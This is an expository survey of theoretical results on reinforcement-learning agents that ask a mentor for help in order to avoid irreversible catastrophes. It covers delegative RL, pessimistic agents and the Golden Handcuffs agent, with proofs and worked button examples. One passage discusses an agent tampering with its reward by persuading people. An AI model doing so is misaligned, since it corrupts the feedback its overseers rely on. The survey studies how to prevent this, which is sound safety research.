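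Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that tries only to maximise its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. Small risks add up over many rounds. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Plaut et al. prove that in general any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. For this case, they construct an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach 0.

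## Regret bounds for finite and structured model classes

BoMAI's guarantees give little information about how fast it learns, partly because its model class is so large that the true model starts with almost no weight. If an agent considers only ten equally likely models, the true one starts at 10%, and theorists can bound how much reward the agent loses in a given time. Kosoy gets such a bound by having the designer list every world the agent might be in. Plaut and colleagues don't need this list, but they restrict how the mentor behaves and how far knowledge carries over between similar situations.

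### A finite list of hypotheses

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, every possible world is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The agent sees the current state, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The reward depends only on the state.

The designer supplies N hypotheses with equal prior weight, and one of them must be true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor's behaviour, and all of them share the same states, actions and rewards.

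Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy from the first step onwards, so an agent that enters a trap keeps accumulating regret, which it would not do under Ebtekar and Cohen's bound.

Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if the mentor meets the two conditions from the previous section under every hypothesis. In those conditions, "long-run value" means the best value achievable in the limit as γ approaches 1, and ε is the minimum chance of taking an action that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. The mentor who presses the button 20% of the time in A and never in B is ε-sane for any ε below 0.2. Waiting in A is allowed because the mentor can still press the button later, and the delay does not reduce long-run value.

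An ε-sane mentor can still perform poorly. If no action does lasting harm, even a mentor who acts at random is ε-sane when ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would do no better than acting at random, so it has to learn to outperform its mentor.

### Sampling a hypothesis and checking for traps

The algorithm divides time into blocks of J steps, without any reset between them, and works as follows:

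1. At the start of a block, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and adopts a policy that is optimal under it. This is the Thompson sampling of the previous section.
2. Before each action, the agent checks whether any remaining hypothesis says that the mentor would never take this action in this state. If one does, the agent delegates the step to the mentor.
3. The agent updates the weights after seeing the next state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
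4. The agent permanently drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η. (This η has nothing to do with the constant in BoMAI's asking rule.) If it drops the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the block taking any action that passes the check, and delegates when none does.

In the button example, the agent starts with a prior of 0.5 on each world and η = 0.05. When it draws B, it waits, since the mentor might wait in either world. When it draws A, it would press, but the mentor would never press under B, so the agent delegates. If B is true, the mentor waits every time, and each delegated wait multiplies the odds on A by 0.8. After 14 of these waits, the weight on A is below 0.05, so the agent drops A and waits from then on. If A is true, the mentor will probably press within 14 delegations, and the first press rules out B.

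Without the threshold, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion could force the agent to delegate. Dropping hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks, but the agent may drop the true one. In A, the mentor has a 4.4% chance of waiting 14 times in a row, after which the agent never presses and loses half of its possible income. In other problems, dropping the true hypothesis could lead the agent into a trap. The probability of ever dropping it is at most η(N − 1), which is 5% here.

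### The regret bound and its proof

Kosoy proves that the regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

C · [ ηN + τ/J + √( (1−γ)·J·ln N / η ) + (1−γ)·J·ln N·(1/ε + a) / η² ]

Here a is the number of actions and C is an unspecified constant. τ measures how much reward the agent can lose from a nonfatal mistake, averaged over the hypotheses. Regret is on a scale from 0 to 1, so a regret of 0.1 means losing about 0.1 reward per step.

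The proof starts with an imaginary agent that receives a signal whenever it is about to drop the truth, and so never does. This agent also never enters a trap. It acts for itself only when the mentor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis, including the true one, and the mentor takes only safe actions. It can still lose reward in three ways, which give the last three terms:

- **Delegating.** The agent delegates when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so the mentor's choice is informative. Each delegation yields information of at least the order of ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times. Each delegation can spoil up to one block, which carries a fraction (1−γ)J of the total weight. A further factor of 1/η appears because the proof compares the agent with one that has drawn the true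 hypothesis, and the chance of drawing it may be as low as η.
- **Following a wrong hypothesis.** If this lowers the rewards in a block, those rewards also tell the agent something about which hypothesis is true. If the rewards would be the same under every hypothesis, nothing is lost. The limit of ln N on total information therefore also limits this loss, and gives the square-root term.
- **Ending a block in a worse state.** The agent may have to recover from non-fatal mistakes, at a cost of about τ per block. Longer blocks mean fewer such losses.

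The term ηN covers the difference between the imaginary agent and the real one, which may drop the truth.

The designer can choose η and J to balance these terms. For a target regret r, setting η = r/N and J = (τ+1)/r makes the bound of order r when

r⁴ = (1−γ) · N² · ln N · (1/ε + a) · (τ+1)

This bounds the average regret over the hypotheses. The regret under any single hypothesis could be N times larger, so a bound that holds for every hypothesis must include another factor of N.

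In the button problem, a = 2, ε is just under 0.2 and τ is a little under 3. The table shows the value of 1/(1−γ), a measure of the horizon, at which the bound falls to 0.1 when C = 1. The other quantities are the same in the rows for larger N.

| Hypotheses | Average regret of 0.1 | Regret of 0.1 under every hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 730,000 steps | 12 million steps |
| 10 | 60 million steps | 600 billion steps |
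| 100 | 12 billion steps | 10^18 steps |

These are upper bounds. The agent in the example needed only 14 delegations, but a designer relying on the theorem can count only on the bounds.

The theorem also limits how often the agent delegates to the mentor. With η = 0.05 and C = 1, the probability of more than 1,000 delegations in the button problem is at most about 20%, on average over the two hypotheses. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer and the designer adjusts η and J to match, the regret bound falls tenfold and the number of delegations grows about tenfold, so the mentor handles a much smaller share of the steps.

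### Why the agent must know its time scale

The designer has to fix η and J for a particular γ. An agent with η = 0.05 and two hypotheses may have a 5% chance of dropping the true one, and running it longer does not help, because a dropped hypothesis never returns. With η = 0.005 the chance is at most 0.5%, but the agent needs 24 delegated waits instead of 14 to drop A. The extra delegation is worthwhile only if the agent can still earn enough reward afterward. This is why Kosoy says her algorithm is not "anytime", meaning that no single setting gives regret that keeps shrinking as the horizon grows.

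The theorem also requires γ to be large enough that the best long-run policy is already optimal. In A, γ must be above about 0.87, since a more short-sighted agent would rather wait. The guarantee therefore improves as the horizon lengthens, while BoMAI's safety argument depends on a short horizon. Kosoy's setting excludes reward tampering by assumption, because the reward is a fixed function of the state and is the same under every hypothesis.

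### Why a safe mentor is not enough

A surgical robot never sees the same patient twice, so nobody can list its possible states, let alone its possible worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (Plaut et al.) describes each situation by n numbers, and the agent may encounter any situation in that space. In each round the agent either acts or asks a mentor, and its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes this payoff, because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

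In the proof that an agent must in general either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, situations are points drawn at random from a line of length 1, divided into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The danger is greatest in the middle of the section, where the payoff drops to 1 − L/(2f), with L a constant that limits how steeply the danger can rise. Both actions are safe at the edges of a section, so knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help an agent predict it in the next.

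Over a million rounds with L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions would face about 31,600 sections. It asks no questions in at least 97% of them, so it has to guess there. It chooses wrongly in about 484,000 rounds, with an average risk of catastrophe of about 0.000008 in each. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 2%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections, the dangerous action would be so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability at least 61%. With a suitable number in between, the agent's probability of survival tends to 0 as the number of rounds grows.

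The construction works because the mentor's safe actions can follow any pattern across the sections. Plaut and colleagues rule out the construction by limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be.

### How complicated a mentor's policy can be

The VC dimension of a class of policies is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. For example, a class might contain every policy that brakes when an obstacle is closer than some cut-off distance. At any single distance, some of these policies brake and others do not, but none brakes for a farther obstacle and not for a nearer one, so the VC dimension is 1. The policies in the impossibility result can follow any pattern across f sections, so their VC dimension is f, which grows without limit.

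The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, if the adversary picks the situations one at a time and some policy in the class fits all the answers. With 1,024 cut-offs, the adversary can repeatedly ask about the middle of the remaining range and declare the learner wrong. Each mistake halves the range, so the dimension is 10. If the cut-off can be any real number, the adversary can continue forever and the dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1.

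A finite VC dimension is enough if nobody can pick situations with arbitrary precision. The usual condition, σ-smoothness, is that no set of situations may come up more than 1/σ times as often as it would under some fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. With σ = 0.1 and a uniform distribution, situations that make up 1% of the space can arise at most 10% of the time.

### Local generalisation

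Restricting the mentor's policy to a simple class is not enough to avoid catastrophe if every small mistake is fatal. Plaut and colleagues consider a payoff that is 1 when the agent does what the mentor would do and 0 otherwise. They prove that the agent then cannot avoid catastrophe without constantly asking the mentor for help, even if the policy class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth.

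They therefore assume local generalisation. If s and s′ are two situations, π(s) is the mentor's action in s, and μ(s, x) is the payoff of taking action x in s, then

| μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′)) | ≤ L · distance(s, s′)

The agent can handle s by copying what the mentor did in a similar situation s′, which adds little risk. For example, if L = 0.5 and the distance between s and s′ is 0.01, copying adds at most 0.005 to the risk.

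If the mentor is optimal, the assumption follows from the more familiar assumption that each action's payoff changes gradually with the situation. A doctor normally expects a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray to carry a similar risk. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the description of the situation has to place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know L or the full description, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

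### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

*Avoiding Catastrophe* leaves open whether an agent can also earn high reward in an environment with traps and no resets while asking the mentor for help less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues show that it can, under the assumptions above. They start from a standard learner that predicts the mentor's action and sees the actual action every time, then add three steps.

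In the first step, the learner asks in only about k of the T rounds, chosen at random, and learns only from those. This multiplies the bound on its mistakes by T/k. For 1,024 cut-offs, the original bound is 10 mistakes, so with a million rounds and k = 31,600, the new bound is about 316.

The second step limits the harm from each mistake. When the learner proposes an action, the agent looks for an earlier question in which the mentor chose the same action in a situation within a distance δ. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. If it finds one, local generalisation guarantees that the action is at most L·δ worse than the mentor's. With δ = 0.001 and L = 1, the 316 mistakes add at most 0.316 to the chance of catastrophe. For a trillion rounds, the parameters become k = 10^9 and δ = 0.000001. The agent may then make 10,000 mistakes, but together they add at most 0.01. The total risk falls because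 the harm from each mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows.

The third step moves to a Markov decision process, where actions determine later states. Regret now compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor avoids loses reward in every later round. Local generalisation must hold for the probabilities of the next state. Since the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour does not depend on them, and the bound from the second step holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof can therefore use payoffs that measure how far the agent's run has drifted from the mentor's. The regret over T rounds is at most T + 1 times the bound from the second step, or about 0.01 per round in the trillion-round example.

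If d is the VC or Littlestone dimension and D is the largest distance between situations the agent meets, the final bounds are of the order of

regret: L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d·ln T + 1/σ)

questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + D^n)

The terms with σ drop out when the Littlestone dimension is finite. Both totals grow more slowly than T, so the share of rounds with a question tends to 0, but this share falls very slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. The table shows T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is the share without the other factors.

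| Numbers per situation (n) | After a million rounds | After a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

The agent has to ask the mentor about a situation within distance δ of almost every situation it meets, and the number of questions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension n. Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large n and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that recorded mentor decisions could replace many of the questions.

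The agent also has to know T in advance. Plaut and colleagues say a standard trick removes this requirement. The agent plans for 1,000 rounds, then starts afresh for 2,000, then 4,000, and so on. The trick works when an early loss becomes negligible over a long run, but it is less clear that it works for catastrophes, because the risk taken in the first 1,000 rounds remains part of the total however long the agent continues.

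*Avoiding Catastrophe* also gives a simpler algorithm, with no unspecified constants, for situations described by a single number. It divides the line into short intervals and asks the mentor once in each. After an interval has been used often, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again. If the mentor changes action at one cut-off and L = 1, then over a million rounds on a line of length 1 the algorithm asks at most 158,000 questions and adds at most 0.004 to the chance of catastrophe. This holds even if an adversary picks every situation and the cut-off can be any real number. Such cut-off rules have infinite Littlestone dimension, so a finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient but not necessary. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against such an adversary.

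### Restricting worlds or restricting mentors

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | N listed processes with finitely many states | Any in which local generalisation holds |
| Mentor | Takes no fatal action and sometimes takes the best one | Follows a fixed rule from a class of limited complexity |
| Agent does about as well as | The optimal policy | The mentor |
| Bounds get worse with | The number of hypotheses | The numbers needed to describe a situation |

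If the mentor never presses the button in either world, the agent of Plaut and colleagues copies the mentor and waits forever, which counts as success even in world A. Kosoy's theorem does not apply to this mentor, who never takes the best action in A. If the mentor instead presses 20% of the time in A, Kosoy's agent can learn to press immediately and outperform the mentor. The theorem of Plaut and colleagues does not apply in this case, because it requires the mentor to give the same answer whenever the situation is the same.

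Kosoy's published regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses, although Plaut and colleagues write that it grows linearly with the number of states. Kosoy leaves a bound in terms of states to future work. A large state space is therefore not an obstacle in itself, but it usually allows far more hypotheses than anyone could list.

### Checking whether the restrictions hold

Kosoy's restriction is most plausible for a machine with a short list of known faults. An engineer who can write down ten possible conditions of a pump, with the probabilities of what follows each action, has a suitable class. The engineer should then check whether the sensors show everything relevant. If the same reading and action lead to different results depending on what happened an hour ago, the reading is not a state in the required sense.

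The condition on the mentor is harder to check because it requires the probability of a fatal error to be exactly zero. Someone who sees no fatal error in 3,000 steps can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 0.1% per step. The designer cannot solve this by adding accidental errors to the hypotheses. If B included a 0.1% chance that the mentor presses the button by accident, pressing would pass the check in both worlds, and the agent would press as soon as it drew A. If the designer leaves these errors out but they still occur at that rate, 14 delegations carry a risk of about 1.4% that the mentor presses the button in B.

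The theorems of Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule contained in the model class. A reader can start checking this by showing the mentor the same case twice. If the answers differ, no fixed rule describes the mentor, and the assumption fails. If the mentor follows a written protocol with a few thresholds, the class is simple and probably contains the mentor's rule. This is much harder to show for a surgeon who relies on intuition, because a class broad enough to contain the surgeon's rule may have an enormous dimension. The mentor also has to be safe, since the agent's risk only comes close to the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

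Researchers can test local generalisation by taking pairs of similar cases and using experts or a simulator to judge what would happen if someone used the action from one case in the other. Such a test can refute the assumption but cannot establish it, because the assumption covers every pair, including rare ones. The assumption is doubtful for software agents, where a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by a few characters from one that erases the disk. A better description of the situation could place the two commands far apart, but the agent would need to recognise that distance before anything went wrong. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

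A reader should also ask for the values of L, D and n together, because doubling every distance halves L, which makes the assumption look milder, but multiplies the D^n term in the number of questions by 2^n, or 1,024 when n = 10.

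## Planning for the worst plausible world-model

A mentor's answers rarely reduce a rich model class to a single world-model, so the agent has to act while several remain plausible. In the button problem with a long horizon, an agent that averages over A and B presses the button because A is likely, and an agent that plans using only A ignores B. A more cautious agent would judge each plan by how well it does in the worst world-model that the agent cannot yet rule out.

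Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define such an agent and call it pessimistic. It has a discounted objective and no episodes. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models by posterior weight.
2. It takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds the coverage fraction κ, a number between 0 and 1.
3. For every policy, it finds the lowest value that any world-model in this set gives. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
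4. It follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value, unless it asks the mentor.

When κ is close to 0, the set contains one world-model and the agent plans much as BoMAI does. Raising κ adds world-models, which can only lower a policy's pessimistic value.

### Pressing and asking

Suppose the weights in the button example are 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, and the discount factor is γ = 0.99. If κ is below 0.9, the set contains only A, where pressing is worth 0.951 and waiting 0.5, so the agent prefers to press. If κ is 0.95, the set also contains B, so pressing has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent waits. B then stays in the set permanently, because waiting never changes the weights.

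A pessimistic agent explores little, so it needs a mentor to show it what else is possible. To decide when to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its posterior, whereas BoMAI calculates how much it expects to learn. The agent then works out how much reward that policy would get in that world-model. If the result exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, it asks the mentor. It also asks whenever its best pessimistic value is 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition.

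Suppose the agent with κ = 0.95 thinks the mentor is equally likely to follow a policy of pressing as soon as possible or one of never pressing. It draws A together with the pressing policy with a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The drawn value is 0.951, which is 0.451 above the agent's pessimistic value of 0.5. The agent asks if the random amount is smaller than this gap, which happens about 22.6% of the time. No other draw can make it ask, so it asks with a probability of about 10% per step.

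If B is true, the mentor waits when asked. This rules out the pressing policy, so the agent stops asking and waits forever. In the same position, BoMAI pressed the button in the next episode. If A is true and the mentor presses, every plan is worth 0 in B, so the mentor stays in charge under the zero condition until the sixth step, when a reward of 1 rules out B.

### Events that have never happened

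κ was easy to choose here because the example included B. A designer who has not thought of the button needs some assurance that the model class includes a model in which the button is dangerous.

Cohen and Hutter define an event E as a set of histories that end with an action, for example all histories in which the agent has just pressed the button. Their safety theorem requires the class to contain the world-model μ_E, which is identical to the true environment μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

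They guarantee this by including in the class every world-model that some program can run within chosen limits on time and memory, and the true environment must be one of these. The limits must allow at least linear running time, and two programs that each stay within the limits must also stay within them when run together. Checking for E must be fast enough to repeat at every step, so if the time limit after t steps is f(t), each check may take at most f(t)/t. A program can then run μ, check for E as it goes and switch to zero rewards, all within the limits. For instance, if the limits allow any polynomial running time, the theorem covers every event that a program can check in polynomial time.

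The theorem says that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − κ) / w(μ_E)

the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. Either the mentor takes it or E never happens. The original statement writes w(μ_E) as c_E · w(μ), where c_E is the ratio of the two prior weights. The proof goes as follows:

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E give the same probability to all data, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed.
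2. When the data come from μ, the chance that its posterior weight ever falls to 1/c of its prior weight is at most 1/c. Because the ratio is fixed, μ_E cannot fall any further than μ. The chance that its weight ever falls to 1 − κ is therefore at most (1 − κ)/w(μ_E).
3. As long as μ_E has more than 1 − κ of the weight, the other world-models have less than κ between them. The set must therefore include μ_E.
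4. Any plan that starts by causing E is worth 0 in μ_E, so its pessimistic value is 0. If some other plan is worth more, the agent follows that one. If not, the zero condition hands the step to the mentor.

In the button problem, B is the zero-reward copy of both A and itself, so w(μ_E) = 0.1 whichever is true. With κ = 0.95, the theorem guarantees only a 50% chance that the agent never presses first, although it will never do so because waiting doesn't change the weights. For a 99% guarantee, a designer has to set κ = 0.999.

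A realistic class requires κ to be much closer to 1. If specifying the true environment takes 100 bits and the copy takes 10 more, w(μ_E) is 2^(−110), and a 99% guarantee needs a κ that differs from 1 by less than 8 × 10^(−36). Cohen and Hutter reply that the true environment would have a much larger weight if the mentor first chose the actions for a long time. This helps against world-models that wrongly predict what the mentor does and sees, but world-models like A and B agree on everything that happens while the mentor waits, so they would still share the weight between them.

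The designer does not have to know how to describe E. But κ must be high enough for the particular E that matters, and a designer who cannot describe E cannot calculate w(μ_E).

### Tampering and imitation

An agent that might cause E could also spend years preparing for it. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with the same probability as in the theorem, an event that has not yet happened is of no use to the agent as a means to reward, because once a plan reaches the action that causes E, the pessimistic value of continuing is 0.

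Cohen and Hutter also suggest informally that pessimism discourages the agent from tampering with its reward. In the earlier example, ordinary work earned 0.6 in both world-models, while persuasion earned 0.7 in the stored-reward model and 0.4 in the given-reward model. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set judges each action by its lower value, 0.6 for work and 0.4 for persuasion, so it does the work. BoMAI needs a prior that ranks the given-reward model first, while the pessimistic agent only needs one that keeps that model in the set. They do not consider the matter settled, since the argument assumes that the class contains such a harmless model with enough weight, and they hold reassuring arguments to a higher standard of rigour than worrying ones.

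If E is "taking an action that the mentor would never take", and a program can check this within the limits, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes such an action. Keeping the agent statistically close to an imitation of the mentor gives a similar result. The agent does not always become indistinguishable from the mentor as κ approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter wondered whether it would, but found a counterexample.

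In the counterexample, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. Whatever κ is, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half by a fixed margin. An outside observer who compares "fair coin" with "slightly biased coin" will therefore eventually become 99% sure of the bias, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

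The observer reaching 99% certainty is itself an event of the kind the safety theorem covers. The event is certain to happen, but for a large enough κ the agent probably does not take the action that completes it. In most runs, the mentor must therefore make the final flip, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the event within reach. The theorem protects only against the agent taking the last step of a disaster, so a mentor who would never have caused the disaster alone can still end up taking that step.

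### Doing as well as the mentor

The performance theorem assumes prior support for the true environment and for the mentor's policy. It also assumes that real rewards never fall below some small positive number, which ensures that the zero condition holds only finitely often. The button example would meet this assumption only if a small amount were added to every real reward. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's value is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of asking goes to 0. Neither result includes a convergence rate.

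The proof first shows that all the world-models in the top set come to agree with the truth about what follows the agent's own behaviour. It then supposes that following the mentor would remain better by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps, and derives a contradiction:

1. The posterior weight of the true environment and the true mentor policy never goes to 0. At the steps in question, the agent therefore draws this pair with at least some fixed probability, sees the margin and may ask.
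2. From these requests it learns to predict accurately what happens when the mentor acts for one step.
3. The mentor's advantage cannot come from that step, because the agent would then copy the mentor for one step and earn the advantage itself. It must come from later steps.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next step, and the one after that. The advantage always has to lie further in the future.
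5. Rewards that start k steps ahead can add at most γ^k to the value. For γ = 0.9 and k = 22, this is 0.098, so a margin of 0.1 is already impossible.

The discount factor is essential here, since an agent that valued all future rewards equally could go on pushing the advantage away forever.

A guarantee that the agent will match the mentor has little value if the agent always defers to the mentor. In a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is almost certainly less likely to exceed human-level reward. He did not know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Suppose one world-model predicts that every reward will be 0 from step 1,000 on, whatever the agent does. If κ is high enough, the agent still has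 this model in its set at step 1,000, so it assigns every plan a value of 0 and defers to the mentor. The class contains such a model for every step number, with decreasing weight.

Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful. An agent with κ = 0.99 should be able to exploit any pattern that its data make 99% certain, so it will beat a human mentor if people often overlook such patterns. They "hesitantly" answer that people do so very often. This is a guess, and they also cite 2003 experiments in which Chris Gaskett found that always planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

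### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent goes back to averaging over all its world-models. Some of these models predict rewards as low as −L, where the designer picks L, so an agent that has earned steady positive rewards has much to lose by trying something new.

The agent computes the highest value any policy has in the Bayes mixture. If this value is −1 or less, a mentor acts. Otherwise the agent follows the best policy, except during occasional periods when it lets a mentor act so that it can learn.

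A small probability of lasting disaster is enough to bring in the mentor. Let p be the probability that every reward from now on will be −L. The value is exactly −L in that case and at most 1 otherwise, so

value ≤ (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − p(L + 1)

This is −1 or less when p is at least 2/(L + 1), which is 2% for L = 99 and 0.2% for L = 999. The required probability is higher when the loss is shorter. If γ = 0.9 and the reward of −99 lasted only one step, it would be about 20%.

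To see the effect on the button, take L = 99 and γ = 0.99, and add a world-model C in which pressing gives 0 for five steps and −99 forever after. Let C take its weight from A, while B keeps 0.1. With 1% on C, pressing is worth

0.951 × (0.89 − 0.01 × 99) = −0.095

and the agent prefers to wait for 0.5. Anything above 0.37% on C has this effect. The mentor is not involved, because waiting remains a good option and the value stays at 0.5. If a mentor presses the button during a learning period, however, the good option is gone. With 2% on C, the value right after the press is −1.06, so a mentor stays in control until the sixth step shows which world-model is true. With 1% it is −0.10, and the agent takes over again as soon as the learning period ends.

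### Measuring novelty

The example only works because C has enough weight. Ebtekar and Cohen show that a prior like AIXI's automatically creates a C for every simple event. The weight of each C depends on how easy it is to single out the present moment.

The stopping complexity of a history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at its end, without reading any further. A program that halts at the first button press is short, so a history ending there has low stopping complexity. A history ending at an ordinary moment during a long wait has high stopping complexity, because the program has to count the steps or identify that moment some other way.

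The proof uses a related quantity, the stopping probability M_stop, which is the chance that a program made of random coin flips halts exactly at the end of the history. Each n-bit program that does this adds 2^(−n) to M_stop. If the shortest has 20 bits, M_stop is at least 2^(−20), about one in a million.

A random program halts at most once, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in a single history add up to no more than 1. At most 100 moments can therefore have a stopping probability of 1% or more. A long life has a limited number of very novel moments, however eventful it is.

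The definition also counts some ordinary moments as novel. "Stop at step 2^30" is a short instruction, so the agent may become cautious at a round-numbered step even if nothing new is happening.

### The safety theorem

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C (not the world-model above) for which a mentor always acts when

M_stop(history) ≥ C / (L + 1)

They also prove that when the agent acts for itself, its chosen action never leads to a history that meets this condition. The main idea is that a universal prior contains world-models in which any program that halts sets off a disaster:

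1. The prior amounts to running a universal computer on random bits. Some of these random programs begin with a particular fixed instruction, i, and continue with two further programs, a predictor and an alarm.
2. The instruction i makes the computer output the predictor's observations and rewards while the alarm program reads the history. Once the alarm halts, every reward is −L.
3. The predictors that fit the history make up the same share of all predictors as the matching programs do of the whole prior. Among the alarms, a share of M_stop halts exactly now.
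4. The probability of −L forever, starting now, is therefore at least 2^(−|i|) · M_stop, where |i| is the length of i in bits.
5. The earlier calculation showed that 2/(L + 1) is enough to trigger the mentor. The condition in the theorem guarantees this when C = 2^(|i|+1).

The claim about actions follows because the value of the present position equals the value of the best action. If the best action led to a history that met the condition, both values would be −1 or less, and a mentor would already be acting.

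A designer usually cares about a recognisable event E rather than about halting programs. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that recognises E. Adding a few bits turns it into a program that halts the first time E happens, so the stopping probability at that moment is at least 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor. With a constant C that also absorbs this factor, this gives the condition from the first section under which the agent never triggers E before a mentor does:

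L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

An event gradually becomes less novel as it repeats. The agent can cause the nth occurrence only if n · log2²(n + 1) is greater than L / 2^(K(E)+C). If L is a thousand times 2^(K(E)+C), mentors must have caused the first 36 occurrences before the agent can cause one. A mentor who presses the button once by mistake therefore does not immediately free the agent to press it.

Golden Handcuffs avoids much of what the pessimistic agent requires. The pessimistic agent's set has to include a copy of the true environment, so κ has to allow for the bits that describe the whole world as well as E. The universal prior contains alarmed copies of every predictor, so an average over all of them always includes a share of about 2^(−K(E)) that predicts disaster. That share doesn't depend on how many bits it takes to describe the world. The prior also doesn't need to include the true environment,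 since the argument about alarms works even if every predictor is wrong.

### The price in mentor time

The agent is useful only if its fear of −L goes away in familiar situations. Ebtekar and Cohen show that it does, provided that the true environment has positive prior weight w(μ) and real rewards are never negative. The expected number of steps at which the value is −1 or less, over the agent's whole life, is at most

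L / (1 − γ) · ln(1 / w(μ))

For L = 99, γ = 0.9 and an environment that takes 100 bits to specify, this is 990 × 69.3, or about 68,600 steps. Each extra bit needed to recognise E doubles the required L and so doubles the bound:

| K(E) + C | Required L | Probability of permanent loss that calls a mentor | Bound on safety deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.2% | 710,000 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.0002% | 727 million |
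| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.0000002% | 744 billion |

At one action per second, the bound for 20 bits is 23 years of a mentor's time. That would be a modest total for many copies of an agent, but the bound for 30 bits is over 23,000 years. C also has to cover the instruction i, which could take hundreds of bits in an ordinary programming language. A theorist can choose a universal computer on which i is short, but this changes the prior and the length of every other description. These are upper bounds, so the agent may need far less help.

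The agent needs mentors for learning as well. At step t, it begins a learning period with probability t^(−1/3), picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. For γ = 0.9, the schedule looks like this:

| Step | Chance of starting a learning period | Length of the period | Mentors' expected share of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 23 steps | at most 35% |
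| 1 billion | 0.1% | 35 steps | at most 5.2% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 46 steps | at most 0.7% |

The exponent of 1/3 balances two growth rates. If the chance of starting a period were t^(−a), the number of steps handed over would grow like T^(1−a), ignoring logarithms, and the bound on losses from wrong beliefs about the mentors would grow like T^(2a). The larger of the two is smallest when a = 1/3, where both grow like T^(2/3), and this gives the agent's regret rate of T^(2/3+ε).

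The constants are much less encouraging. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls against its best mentor, and the largest term with a single mentor is

4 · (L + 2)² · T^(2/3) · ln(1 / w(μ))

No shortfall can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below T. For L = 99 and a 100-bit environment, this takes about 2.4 × 10^19 steps, or more than 700 years for an agent that acts a billion times a second. Doubling L multiplies the required number of steps by about 60. If the agent chooses among ten equally likely mentors, the largest term is 100 times bigger. The theorem shows that this kind of caution does not permanently prevent good performance, but it does not give a designer a useful estimate of how long to wait.

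### Why the proof looks only a few steps ahead

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that an agent's confidence that it will never see a negative reward can grow more slowly than any computable function. This rules out a natural proof of the bound on safety deferrals, which would show that the agent soon gains that confidence.

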